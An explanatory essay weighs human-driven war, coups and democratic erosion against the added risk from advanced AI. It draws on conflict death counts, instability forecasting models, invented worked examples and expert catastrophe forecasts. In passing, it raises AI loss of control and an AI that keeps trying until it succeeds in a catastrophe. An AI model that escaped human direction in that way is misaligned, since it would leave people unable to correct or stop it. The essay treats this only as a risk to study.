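# Human-driven political instability and the added risk from advanced AI

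## What counts as political instability, and what it means for AI to add to it

Political instability is a serious breakdown, or the threat of one, in how people hold or transfer power, within a state or between states. The term covers wars, coups, mass unrest and the collapse of democratic rules. All of these are far older than computers, and organized violence is at its highest level in decades. Advanced AI means general-purpose systems that match or exceed skilled people at many tasks and can act with some independence. A newer worry is that these systems will make such breakdowns more likely or more deadly, or will cause disasters of their own. A common reply is that human conflict has always been the bigger danger. Judging that reply requires knowing how much instability would happen without advanced AI, and what it means for AI to "add" to a risk that already exists.

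### The main forms

War between states and civil war differ in who fights. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records an armed conflict when a dispute over government or territory causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year and at least one side is the government of a state. It classifies the conflict as a war if there are at least 1,000 such deaths in a year. A conflict is interstate only if the parties that first stated the dispute are both governments, so a civil war is still a civil war if foreign troops join the rebels or help the government fight them. UCDP's widest category, organized violence, also includes fighting between non-government armed groups and deliberate attacks on civilians by governments or organized groups.

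Powell and Thyne, who keep a worldwide list of coups since 1950, define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Because a coup comes from inside the state, rebels who march on the capital from the countryside are fighting a civil war, even if they drive the president into exile.

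Democratic erosion is slower. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* uses "backsliding" for any state-led weakening or elimination of the institutions that sustain a democracy, including coups. But Bermeo finds that open-ended coups and blatant election-day fraud have declined since the Cold War, while elected leaders more often enlarge their own powers step by step and tilt elections well before the vote. The word "erosion" is best kept for this gradual kind of backsliding, which cannot be dated to a single day. The University of Gothenburg (2026) reported in *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline "unprecedented"* that nearly a quarter of the world's countries were backsliding in 2025.

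Researchers sometimes disagree about which label fits. The Center for Systemic Peace, which maintains the long-running Polity dataset on political regimes, lists a successful coup in the United States on 20 January 2025. It points to a Supreme Court ruling that gave the presidency broad legal immunity, and it rates executive authority as unlimited from that date. Yet an elected president took office on schedule that day and nobody illegally removed a sitting one, so Powell and Thyne's definition would not cover it. Even if one accepts the Center's coding, the change it describes looks more like erosion than a coup.

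Mass unrest, meaning protests, strikes or riots too large for ordinary policing, is the loosest category, and most datasets count it only when many people die. One example is the dataset of the Political Instability Task Force, a research group that the US government set up in 1994 and the CIA funded. *PITF*, the group's codebook (Marshall, Gurr and Harff, 2019), requires each side to mobilize at least 1,000 people, and the conflict to kill at least 1,000 in all and more than 100 in at least one year. The Iranian revolution of 1979 qualifies as a revolutionary war, but most of the movements that brought down the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 and 1990 do not, because neither side used much violence.

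### What predicted instability before modern AI

The same task force made a well-known attempt to forecast these events from human causes alone. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) lists every episode of civil war, genocide or "adverse regime change" between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people. Adverse regime changes include sharp turns toward authoritarian rule, radical revolutions and the collapse of central authority. The list contains 141 episodes, half of which combined several types. Instability began in only 1.9% of roughly 7,500 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year).

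Because these events are so rare, Goldstone and colleagues borrowed a method from medicine, where researchers who study an uncommon cancer compare patients with similar people who stayed healthy. They matched each of the 117 onsets for which they had reliable data from two years earlier with three stable countries from the same region and year. If instability began in a sub-Saharan African country in 1969, they compared that country's condition in 1967 with that of three others in the region that had been free of instability from 1965 to 1971. They drew the 351 comparison cases three separate times so that the result would not depend on a single draw.

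The model needed only four variables, of which regime type mattered most. It sorts governments into full autocracies, partial autocracies, full democracies, and partial democracies with or without "factionalism". Marshall and Cole (2023), in *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies*, describe factionalism as an advanced stage of polarization, in which large blocs see control of the state as the best or only way to settle their disputes. Other things being equal, the odds of instability in a factional partial democracy were about 37 times those in a full autocracy. The size of this difference is uncertain (the range is 13.5 to 101 times), but the odds were clearly higher. Partial autocracies and partial democracies without factionalism had about six times the odds of full autocracies, while full democracies did not differ reliably from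 them.

The second variable was infant mortality, a common stand-in for poverty and weak public services. The odds of instability were nearly seven times as high in countries at the 75th percentile as in those at the 25th. Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring states multiplied the odds by 22, though only 11 onsets occurred in such neighbourhoods. State discrimination against a minority roughly doubled the odds overall and tripled them for civil war. Once the model had these four variables, inequality, ethnic diversity, oil exports, inflation and the share of young people in the population improved it little or not at all. Neural networks, the family of methods behind today's AI, did not forecast substantially better than the plain regression.

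On the matched samples, the model classified about 80% of onsets and 82% of stable cases correctly. Goldstone and colleagues also ran a harder test, to see how well an analyst using the model from 1994 would have done. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they re-estimated the model using only earlier data, ranked every eligible country, and treated the top fifth as warnings. The top fifth included 18 of the decade's 21 onsets, along with 233 country-years in which no onset occurred. Onsets therefore occurred in about 7% of country-years with a warning, against 0.3% of those without one. The model can help a foreign ministry decide where to look, but it is far from accurate enough to predict which country will become unstable.

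The test was also not fully blind, because the researchers had seen data from nearly the whole period when they chose their four variables. The cleanest evidence comes from four onsets that they added to the data afterwards. Three of these ranked in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases is a small sample.

*Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001) showed that the task force's earlier models gave probabilities that were too high and performed worse than reported. The 2010 model uses King and Zeng's corrections. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the coding of factionalism already includes low-level violence, so the model partly uses violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of protest and violence, and the effect of regime type barely changed.

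Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model's predictive power peaked in the decade of the original test and then declined. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, account for only part of the decline. They concluded that the drivers of instability change over time. The old predictors were already losing power before advanced AI existed, so a further decline in the 2020s would not by itself be evidence that AI was the cause.

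No one can simply rerun the model for 2026 either, because its regime categories come from the Polity data. US funding for that data ended in February 2020, after a consultant to the task force wrote an algorithm to automate the coding. The Center for Systemic Peace has put general updates on hold, and its public data stop at 2018. The model also never covered wars between states, which are the wars most likely to involve nuclear weapons.

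### How AI could add to the risk

The baseline risk of a bad outcome is the risk that would exist if AI advanced no further. The added risk is the risk with advanced AI minus that baseline. It can be negative, for instance if better intelligence analysis prevented a war that would otherwise have started from a misunderstanding. For questions about the future, the baseline includes the AI of 2026. For a war that has already happened, the useful comparison is with the same war without AI.

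AI can be an amplifier, making an existing human danger more likely or more harmful, as software that speeds up the choice of targets in a war does. In such cases, the danger would disappear without the human conflict. AI can also be an independent source of danger, which could cause harm even if no human group were seeking conflict or power. The standard concern of this kind is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

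A related idea, from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, is the risk factor, which raises the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects) but need not be one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, states with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them against their rivals. Such a war might leave most of humanity alive and still push governments toward nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI well short of human-level intelligence can also be a risk factor, because it shifts power between states, companies and citizens and degrades the information they rely on. They present this as a hypothesis, tracing causal pathways without estimating their strength, and they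 deliberately say little about AI's benefits, so we can't conclude from their paper whether AI increases the risk on balance, or by how much.

One way to classify AI risks is as accidents, in which a system malfunctions; misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a system to do harm; and structural risks, in which AI changes the conditions under which people make decisions. Misuse and structural risks will mostly amplify existing instability. Accidents are harder to classify. A faulty missile warning is an accident, but it can start a war only between states that already have missiles pointed at each other.

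### A worked example with invented figures

Published estimates of these risks exist, but round numbers show the arithmetic better. Every figure in what follows is invented.

If the chance of a great-power war is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one is 0.99 for a single year and 0.99²⁵, or 77.8%, for 25 years. The baseline chance of at least one war in 25 years is therefore 22.2%.

Now suppose AI acts as an amplifier and multiplies the yearly chance by 1.5. Replacing 0.99 with 0.985 in the same calculation gives a 25-year chance of 31.5%. Suppose AI also brings a separate 0.2% yearly chance of a comparable disaster that needs no human conflict. The chance of avoiding both for 25 years is (0.985 × 0.998)²⁵, or 65.2%, so the chance of at least one is 34.8%. The added risk is 12.6 percentage points, with about nine from the amplifier and a little over three from the independent source.

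People sometimes argue that because the baseline is so large, AI's addition must be small by comparison. With an amplifier it goes the other way. Had the yearly chance of war been 0.1%, the same multiplier would have added about one point over 25 years. At 1% it adds nine. The more dangerous the world already is, the more there is for AI to multiply. (This holds up to a yearly chance of about 3%. Beyond that, a war within 25 years is so likely anyway that there is less left to add.)

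AI could also reduce the danger of war in this example. If it cut the yearly chance of war to 0.8% but added a 0.2% yearly danger of its own, the 25-year total would be 22.2%, the same as the baseline. The added risk would be zero, even though a different kind of danger had replaced some of the danger of war.

### Dividing the blame

The 34.8% can't be divided into separate shares for AI and human conflict, because some disasters need both causes. Over 1,000 years, the invented figures give about ten great wars that would have happened without AI, five more that happen only because AI made a human rivalry worse, and two disasters caused by AI alone. Of these seventeen disasters, seven would not happen without AI and fifteen would not happen without human conflict. Those counts add up to twenty-two because both include the five wars that needed both causes.

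Splitting those five wars evenly between the two causes would be arbitrary, because removing either cause would have prevented each war. On these numbers, human conflict is the larger cause, by fifteen to seven. Reducing the danger from AI could still be the better investment, depending on how hard each cause is to remove. Nobody has yet found a way to remove rivalry between great powers.

There is a further difficulty with real events. Even if AI did raise the number of wars from ten to fifteen, no war would arrive with a label saying whether it was one of the original ten. So it is better to ask of each case:

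1. Who made the decisive choices?
2. What would probably have happened without AI?
3. What did AI change?
4. How strong is the evidence?

The first question separates cases where leaders chose to fight, or officers chose to rebel, from cases where no political actor gave an order. The second applies the baseline to a single event. The third is needed because AI can change how fast a war moves or how many people it kills without affecting the decision to fight.

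The answer to the fourth question will often be disappointing. Goldstone and colleagues could compare each country that became unstable with three that stayed stable. But advanced AI is reaching all the great powers at about the same time, and no one can observe the same crisis with and without it. For the second question, researchers have to rely on weaker evidence, such as what officials wrote at the time, how similar crises went in earlier decades, and whether the plans predated the software.

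## The wars of 2025 and the argument that human conflict is the larger threat

Deaths from organized violence are the best-measured part of the baseline. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) released its figures for 2025 in June 2026. Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Eight of these were between states, up from two in 2023. Thirteen were wars, the most since 1992. Organized violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people in 2025.

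Three wars accounted for about four-fifths of battle-related deaths, and the other 62 conflicts accounted for the rest. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people, which is 62% of all battle-related deaths and 39% of all deaths from organized violence. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) reports 77,700 dead on the Russian side and 14,000 on the Ukrainian side. The war between Israel and Hamas killed 14,400, and the fighting between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) killed 12,200.

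The largest change from 2024 was the rise in killings of civilians in Sudan. Worldwide deaths from one-sided violence, Uppsala's term for deliberate attacks on civilians, rose from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025, according to Rustad (2026) in *Conflict trends*, the yearly report of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The rise was mainly due to the massacre in El Fasher, the last city in Darfur where Sudan's army still had troops. The RSF besieged the city for 18 months, took it in October 2025 and massacred its inhabitants. NPR's *Conflicts around the globe hit highest levels since World War II* (2026) cites a UN figure of more than 60,000 dead in a few days. Deaths from one-sided violence rose by about 62,000 worldwide, while total deaths in the Uppsala count rose by about 58,000, so deaths from all other violence in the count fell slightly.

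### How Uppsala counts the dead

Staff at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) search news databases for words such as "kill", "wounded" and "massacre". UCDP estimates that this yields roughly 50,000 reports a year. Coders read each report, add material from aid groups, the UN and local monitors, and record 10,000 to 12,000 separate events, each with a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths. The published totals add up the best estimates. In NPR's *Global violence reaches record levels due to war and attacks on civilians* (2026), project manager Therése Pettersson said that the coders usually believe a warring party about its own losses but not necessarily about the enemy's.

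UCDP's method tends to undercount deaths. It may leave out deaths when nobody can tell which group did the killing, and it excludes deaths from hunger and disease even when war caused the hunger. News coverage is also incomplete. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024), in *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars*, cite a finding that international news covered only 28.5% of deadly insurgent attacks in Afghanistan in 2008. They also asked UCDP's own coders how inaccurate the recorded figures might be. The coders' answers imply that an event with one recorded death has, on average, about two real ones, and that an event with 100 recorded deaths has about 130. For events above 23,000 deaths, their answers imply that the recorded figure is on average slightly too high. These estimates are expert opinions, not checks against graves or death registers, but they suggest that the count is least reliable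 for small, remote conflicts.

### Why the totals and rankings differ

PRIO takes its figures from Uppsala, and the two institutes' totals agree, although they use terms differently. Rustad describes PRIO's total of 245,000 as "battle-related deaths", a term Uppsala uses only for deaths in fighting that involves a state. Such fighting killed about 153,000 people, and fighting between non-state groups killed another 14,500. With the 76,500 civilians, the sum is 244,000, which matches both totals apart from rounding. The abstract on PRIO's website gives "more than 255,000", presumably a typing error, since the components don't add up to it.

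The rankings are also consistent. Uppsala calls 2025 the second deadliest year since the Rwandan genocide, while PRIO calls it the third deadliest since 1989, a period that includes 1994, the year of the genocide. Both rankings therefore place one year after 1994 ahead of 2025. DW's *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026) names that year as 2021, but it was almost certainly 2022. *Organized violence 1989–2023, and the prevalence of organized crime groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues, 2024) puts 2022 at 310,000 deaths, and *Deaths in Organized Violence*, Poleg's chart of the current Uppsala series, shows a recent peak of about 317,000 in the same year.

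Some of this confusion comes from revisions, which can be large. Uppsala University first put deaths in 2024 at nearly 160,000 and now puts them at about 187,000. UCDP's *Number of Deaths* originally gave a total of 119,100 for 2021, but in Rustad's ranking, battle-related deaths alone now exceed 153,000 for that year. The 2025 figure will probably change too, especially for Sudan and Ukraine.

*Global trends in armed conflict*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports a different trend from Uppsala's, with conflict deaths falling slightly from 249,000 in 2024 to 238,000 in 2025. The two counts are close for 2025 and differ mostly on 2024. SIPRI also counts six interstate conflicts, while Uppsala counts eight, partly because Uppsala treats whoever controls a state's capital as its government. The Houthis hold Yemen's capital, Sanaa, so Uppsala classes both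 Israel's strikes on them and the American and British campaign against them in the Red Sea as interstate conflicts. SIPRI leaves both out and adds the fighting between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The total therefore depends partly on definitions, though both institutes agree that the number of interstate conflicts doubled in a year.

### The argument for putting conflict first

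From figures like these, many people draw a conclusion about AI. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Human conflict already kills people on a large scale.
2. It has political causes that scholars recognise.
3. Few deaths, if any, can be traced to AI alone.
4. So attention should go first to human conflict.

Hardly anyone sets out this argument in full, but several writers have defended something close to it. An opinion column in the South China Morning Post, written when prominent researchers were calling for a pause in AI development, placed rogue AI "in the realms of fiction" and called war between the two superpowers the "real and present danger".

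The economist Tyler Cowen gave a more careful version of this argument in Marginal Revolution's *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?* (2022), just after Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on alert. Cowen thought the chance of nuclear use was low then, but not zero, because people make errors and misread each other. He worried that the same kind of crisis would recur over a few centuries, with more nuclear powers each time. His version is much harder to dismiss because it relies on small chances adding up, not on how many people war killed last year.

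Pinker (2018), in *Enlightenment Now*, called nuclear weapons and climate change the world's "two most pressing problems", and an essay Pinker adapted from the book treats AI as one more item on an inflated list of doomsday fears. But Pinker is also the best-known defender of the view that war has declined, so someone who argues from the scale of present killing that human conflict is the larger threat can cite Pinker's doubts about AI but will have trouble using the rest of Pinker's argument.

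A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that is happening now. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find it in the popular media, where critics include Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg. These critics usually mean the present harms of AI, such as biased software, but their reasoning has the same form as the argument about human conflict.

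### Scale and causes

The claim about scale is true, and if anything too modest, given what the Uppsala method leaves out.

The claim about causes also holds up, though the death counts don't support it. Uppsala's researchers suggest that the record number of interstate conflicts fits the end of an American-led order. When Bartlett asked whether the Trump administration had made wars worse, Pettersson replied that the data cannot establish such a link and that the trend began earlier. The record of who made the decisions is better evidence. Russia's government ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sudan's war began in April 2023 as a power struggle between the heads of the army and the RSF, who had carried out a coup together in 2021. RSF commanders chose to besiege El Fasher, and RSF fighters filmed themselves shooting its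 people. Nothing in the public record suggests that an AI system shaped any of these choices, and the invasion, the war in Sudan and the attack on El Fasher would very probably have happened without AI.

Understanding what causes a conflict does not mean knowing how to stop it. El Fasher was under siege for a year and a half, in full view of the world. Shayna Lewis, a Sudan specialist who helped document RSF violence for the UN Security Council, told NPR that the diplomatic gridlock over Gaza and Ukraine had spread to Sudan. Governments condemned the killing but did nothing to stop it. El Fasher is an awkward example for any argument that conflict deserves attention because people understand it, since more understanding would not obviously have helped.

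### Deaths "from AI alone"

The claim that few deaths trace back to AI alone is probably also true, but it excludes deaths that AI helped cause. In the invented example of the seventeen disasters, five wars happened only because AI made a human rivalry worse. A count of deaths from AI alone would leave out all five wars, along with any death in which software picked the target and a person approved the strike.

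The Uppsala data could not show the effect of AI in any case. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh 2026) lists every variable in the dataset. They cover the parties, the place, the date, the sources and the number of dead, but not the weapon or any software that helped to aim it. "Arms" means any material means, from manufactured weapons to sticks, stones, fire and water. A missile strike on an AI-selected building and a killing with a stick would look the same in the data. Uppsala's researchers studied drones separately in *Organized violence 1989–2021 and drone warfare* (Davies, Pettersson and Öberg 2022), and measuring the effect of AI would also take a separate study.

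SIPRI says that armed forces now routinely use AI-assisted targeting, autonomous weapons and drone swarms. Faster targeting could increase deaths by allowing more strikes, or reduce them by shortening a war or directing fire away from civilians. Nobody knows whether AI raised or lowered total deaths in the wars of 2025, or by how much. People who argue that human conflict is the larger threat treat this effect as if it were close to zero.

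### From past deaths to future priorities

Even if AI had killed nobody so far, that wouldn't mean conflict should take priority. Past deaths are not a fair guide to future ones when a danger is unprecedented. Nuclear weapons, for example, had killed no one in 1944, the year before the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

A short record without a disaster is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a disaster has the same chance *p* of happening every year and has not happened in *n* years. The probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the usual statistical test rules out any *p* that makes this probability less than 5%. If AI systems of roughly today's kind have existed for three years, a record without a disaster is compatible with any yearly chance from zero to 63%. Because the systems change every few months, the early years are weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

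Cowen's worry about nuclear weapons has a milder form of the same problem. With 81 years since the last nuclear attack, *p* is 3.6% a year. That would mean a 60% chance of at least one attack in the next 25 years, and the record since 1945 is too short to rule out a risk that large. The true figure may be far lower, but the history of deaths can't show that, so people have to reason about missiles, leaders and close calls. The history of deaths doesn't help with AI either, which is why so much of the debate relies on experts' probability estimates.

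Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that any path from today's systems to human extinction would pass certain checkpoints, which would show when the danger had become pressing enough to take priority. This is a better rule for sceptics than waiting for deaths, since it would be too late by the time the danger first appeared in the Uppsala data. The rule seems sensible, provided that the checkpoints concern what AI systems can do and how they behave.

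The argument also relies on the assumption that attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other. There is some evidence that public concern does not work this way. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom read headlines about AI catastrophe. The headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. They did not ask about war, though, and a survey can't show what happens to budgets or a foreign minister's time, which are limited.

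The argument that human conflict is the larger threat is stronger when it rests on how AI amplifies human rivalry rather than on death tolls. In the earlier worked example, the 25-year chance of a great war or comparable disaster was 34.8% with AI. Removing everything AI adds would lower it to 22.2%. Halving the underlying human danger and leaving AI as it is would lower it to 21.2%, because AI would have less rivalry to amplify. The figures are invented, but the mechanism is real, so people who worry mainly about AI still have good reason to care about peace. The example doesn't account for how hard each step would be, and nobody has a good estimate for either.

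### Has war declined?

Pinker's 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* argued that violence of nearly every kind has fallen over the centuries. It measures modern war mainly by deaths per head of world population. By Pinker's figures, battle deaths fell from about 300 a year per 100,000 people during the Second World War to almost 30 during the Korean War and fewer than one in the early 21st century. In 2025 there were 153,000 battle-related deaths in a world of about 8.2 billion people, or 1.9 per 100,000. That rate is higher than it was around 2005 but far lower than during the Korean War.

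The political scientist Bear Braumoeller objected, in *Only the Dead* (2019), that this rate falls whenever the world's population grows, even if states are as ready to fight as ever. Braumoeller looked instead at how often states use force against others they could plausibly fight, and at how deadly wars are relative to the populations of the countries fighting them. Neither measure showed a long decline. States started fewer conflicts after the Cold War ended, but the wars that did start were no less likely than before to grow into enormous ones.

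By the same logic, the records of 2025 call for some caution. The United Nations had 55 members at the end of 1946 and has 193 now, so far more governments can fight each other or face a rebellion. The 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries, with five in Myanmar alone. And a border clash that kills 25 people counts as one interstate conflict, just as the war in Ukraine does.

A few huge wars account for most of the deaths. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, their sizes roughly follow a power law, a pattern in which very large events are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would imply. The share of wars that kill at least *x* people is proportional to *x* raised to the power of about −0.53, so each tenfold increase in size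 leaves about 30% as many wars. Because those wars are ten times as deadly, each step up accounts for about three times as many deaths as the one below it. The Second World War, with more than 16 million battle deaths, was far deadlier than nearly every other war in the data.

Such a pattern makes trends very hard to detect. Clauset counted 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939 and only five from 1940 to 2003. That looks like progress, and it may be. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying danger never changed, quiet spells of this length turned up often. The peace between the big powers would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statistics alone could tell it from luck. (This doesn't show that nothing changed after 1945. A real improvement could be hiding in data this noisy.)

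In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion using a much longer record, covering 2,000 years. Because the sources for ancient wars are poor, they tested whether errors in those sources would change the result. They found no trend in the time between very large conflicts. They also found that the average death toll of past large wars considerably understates what one should expect, because the worst possible war is unlikely to have happened yet. To avoid estimating more deaths than there are people, they capped the toll at the world's population.

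In reply to an earlier version of Taleb's criticism, Pinker said that he had described a past decline in the book, had never promised that it would continue, and had discussed power laws at length. His reply is fair. Pinker's rates and Clauset's statistics can both be right, because the fall in the death rate since 1945 can't establish the chance of another world war.

This supports the argument that conflict is a larger threat than AI, but not in its usual form. A year with 244,600 deaths is a poor measure of the danger of war, because most of that danger lies in a war that may be hundreds of times larger. Nobody has seen the worst war humans could fight, and anyone who takes it seriously has accepted that past deaths are a poor guide, so the argument can no longer treat war as a measured threat and AI as a speculative one.

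### Could AI help to prevent wars?

The comparison between the two threats would be rather different if AI helped governments predict wars or settle disputes. Working systems of both kinds exist.

The most thoroughly tested early-warning system is VIEWS, which researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run on the Uppsala data. It combines many statistical and machine-learning models into monthly forecasts of political violence, up to three years ahead, for countries and for small squares on a map. It is not advanced AI in the sense of a general-purpose system. Its great merit is that the team publishes each forecast in advance. In *ViEWS2020* (2021), Hegre, Bell and colleagues checked the forecasts for Africa that they had published between July 2018 and December 2019. The system did well compared with their earlier tests on data from 2015 to 2017, so its apparent skill wasn't just a product of hindsight.

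Much of that skill, however, comes from predicting that places at war will stay at war. The new forecasts in the same article predicted near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which few diplomats would have disputed. Changes in the level of violence are harder to predict. When the VIEWS team later invited other researchers to predict rises and falls in violence across Africa from October 2020 to March 2021, a combination of all the entries did modestly better than the average entry. First outbreaks in countries that have long been peaceful are the hardest to predict. Mueller and Rauh, in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), found that the topics in more than four million newspaper articles give some warning of these outbreaks, but false alarms remain common because the events are so rare. All such systems also learn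 from news reports, so gaps in the reporting become gaps in their data.

Better forecasts would help only where a lack of warning is the obstacle. In El Fasher it wasn't.

The largest test of AI mediation so far used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with more than 5,700 participants in Britain. Small groups considered a divisive policy question. Each person wrote an opinion in private, and a language model drafted several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank them. The group then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and their views were closer together afterwards. The revised statements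 also reflected criticism from the minority.

Still, 56% is a narrow win, and the human mediators were ordinary participants who were paid a bonus for good statements but had no diplomatic training. The experiment also included no military commanders. Konya and colleagues came closer to a real war in 2024, when they used similar methods with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of the peacebuilders on each side supported. That is remarkable in the middle of the Gaza war, but the participants already worked for peace, and the governments and armed groups doing the fighting took no part.

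There is also reason to doubt that better drafting would stop many wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that states often fight even though both would gain from a deal, because each has reason to bluff about its strength or because neither can trust the other to keep its word. An AI mediator might expose some bluffs if both sides gave it honest information, but it can't make a promise binding. Ukraine's government already has well-worded peace proposals to consider, and its difficulty is that Russia could sign one and attack again three years later.

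## Forecasts of catastrophe from war and from AI

The most ambitious attempt to collect probability estimates for future catastrophes is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran from June to October 2022. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so its AI forecasts record what well-informed people used to expect. Its great advantage is that participants judged nuclear weapons and AI against the same definitions of disaster.

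### How the tournament worked

The institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the next year or two. Some of the experts specialised in a particular danger, such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others studied existential risk in general. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the institute planned to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce estimates that both groups could accept.

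The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for questions about years after 2030 they used a method called reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would predict, and those who guessed most accurately scored best. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that there were also prizes for good written arguments. Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts while debating in teams, and each team wrote a summary of its main arguments.

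The two sides did not converge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and that distant dates made this easier because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. In the comments on the announcement, one participant gave a more mundane explanation: replies often took more than a week, by which time the person waiting had forgotten the argument.

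The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of all humans within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people. It counted any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction. The Second World War, which killed about 3% of the world's population, would fall well short of the threshold for catastrophe. The institute asked about nuclear weapons, whoever might use them, rather than war in general. Neither a great-power war fought with conventional weapons nor a nuclear war that killed 300 million people would count as a nuclear catastrophe.

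### Which danger ranked higher

The final median forecasts for nuclear weapons and AI were:

| Outcome | Superforecasters: nuclear | Superforecasters: AI | Specialists: nuclear | Specialists: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 1.83% | 0.73% | 3.4% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 2.13% | 8% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
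| Extinction by 2050 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% | 0.55% | 3% |

Whether nuclear weapons or AI ranked as the greater risk depended on the outcome, the group and the date. The superforecasters thought that by 2100 a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The specialists' forecasts for 2100 were higher for AI on both outcomes. For 2030, the forecasts for nuclear weapons were higher than or equal to those for AI in every comparison.

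The specialist columns need to be compared with care, because 13 nuclear specialists judged nuclear weapons and a separate group of about 30 AI specialists judged AI. It is possible that no one in either group thought AI was the bigger danger. People who study a danger may also have been more alarmed by it to begin with. The superforecasters' answers are better for ranking the two risks, because the same 88 people judged both.

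Their ranking reverses between catastrophe and extinction because they expected more people to survive a nuclear disaster than an AI one. As a crude estimate, dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast implies that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with more than one AI catastrophe in six. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants pointed out that a nuclear war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic. They disagreed most about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet and ruin harvests. Some participants made the same point about remote people when discussing AI. Others replied that an AI system, unlike a bomb, could keep trying and might need to succeed only once.

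Forecasters also did not agree on a starting point for the nuclear estimates. Most counted zero nuclear catastrophes, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far below the 10% threshold. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years. One team said the choice could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between the various dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear catastrophe more likely. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only once, in a survey after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody yet spent anything on catastrophic risks. Hadshar's explanation is that they saw AI as underfunded at the time. This matters for the argument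 that conflict should come first, because someone can consistently believe that war is the likelier catastrophe and still want extra money to go to AI risk.

### How the forecasts have held up

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, none of them about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual results, and the specialists 24.6%.

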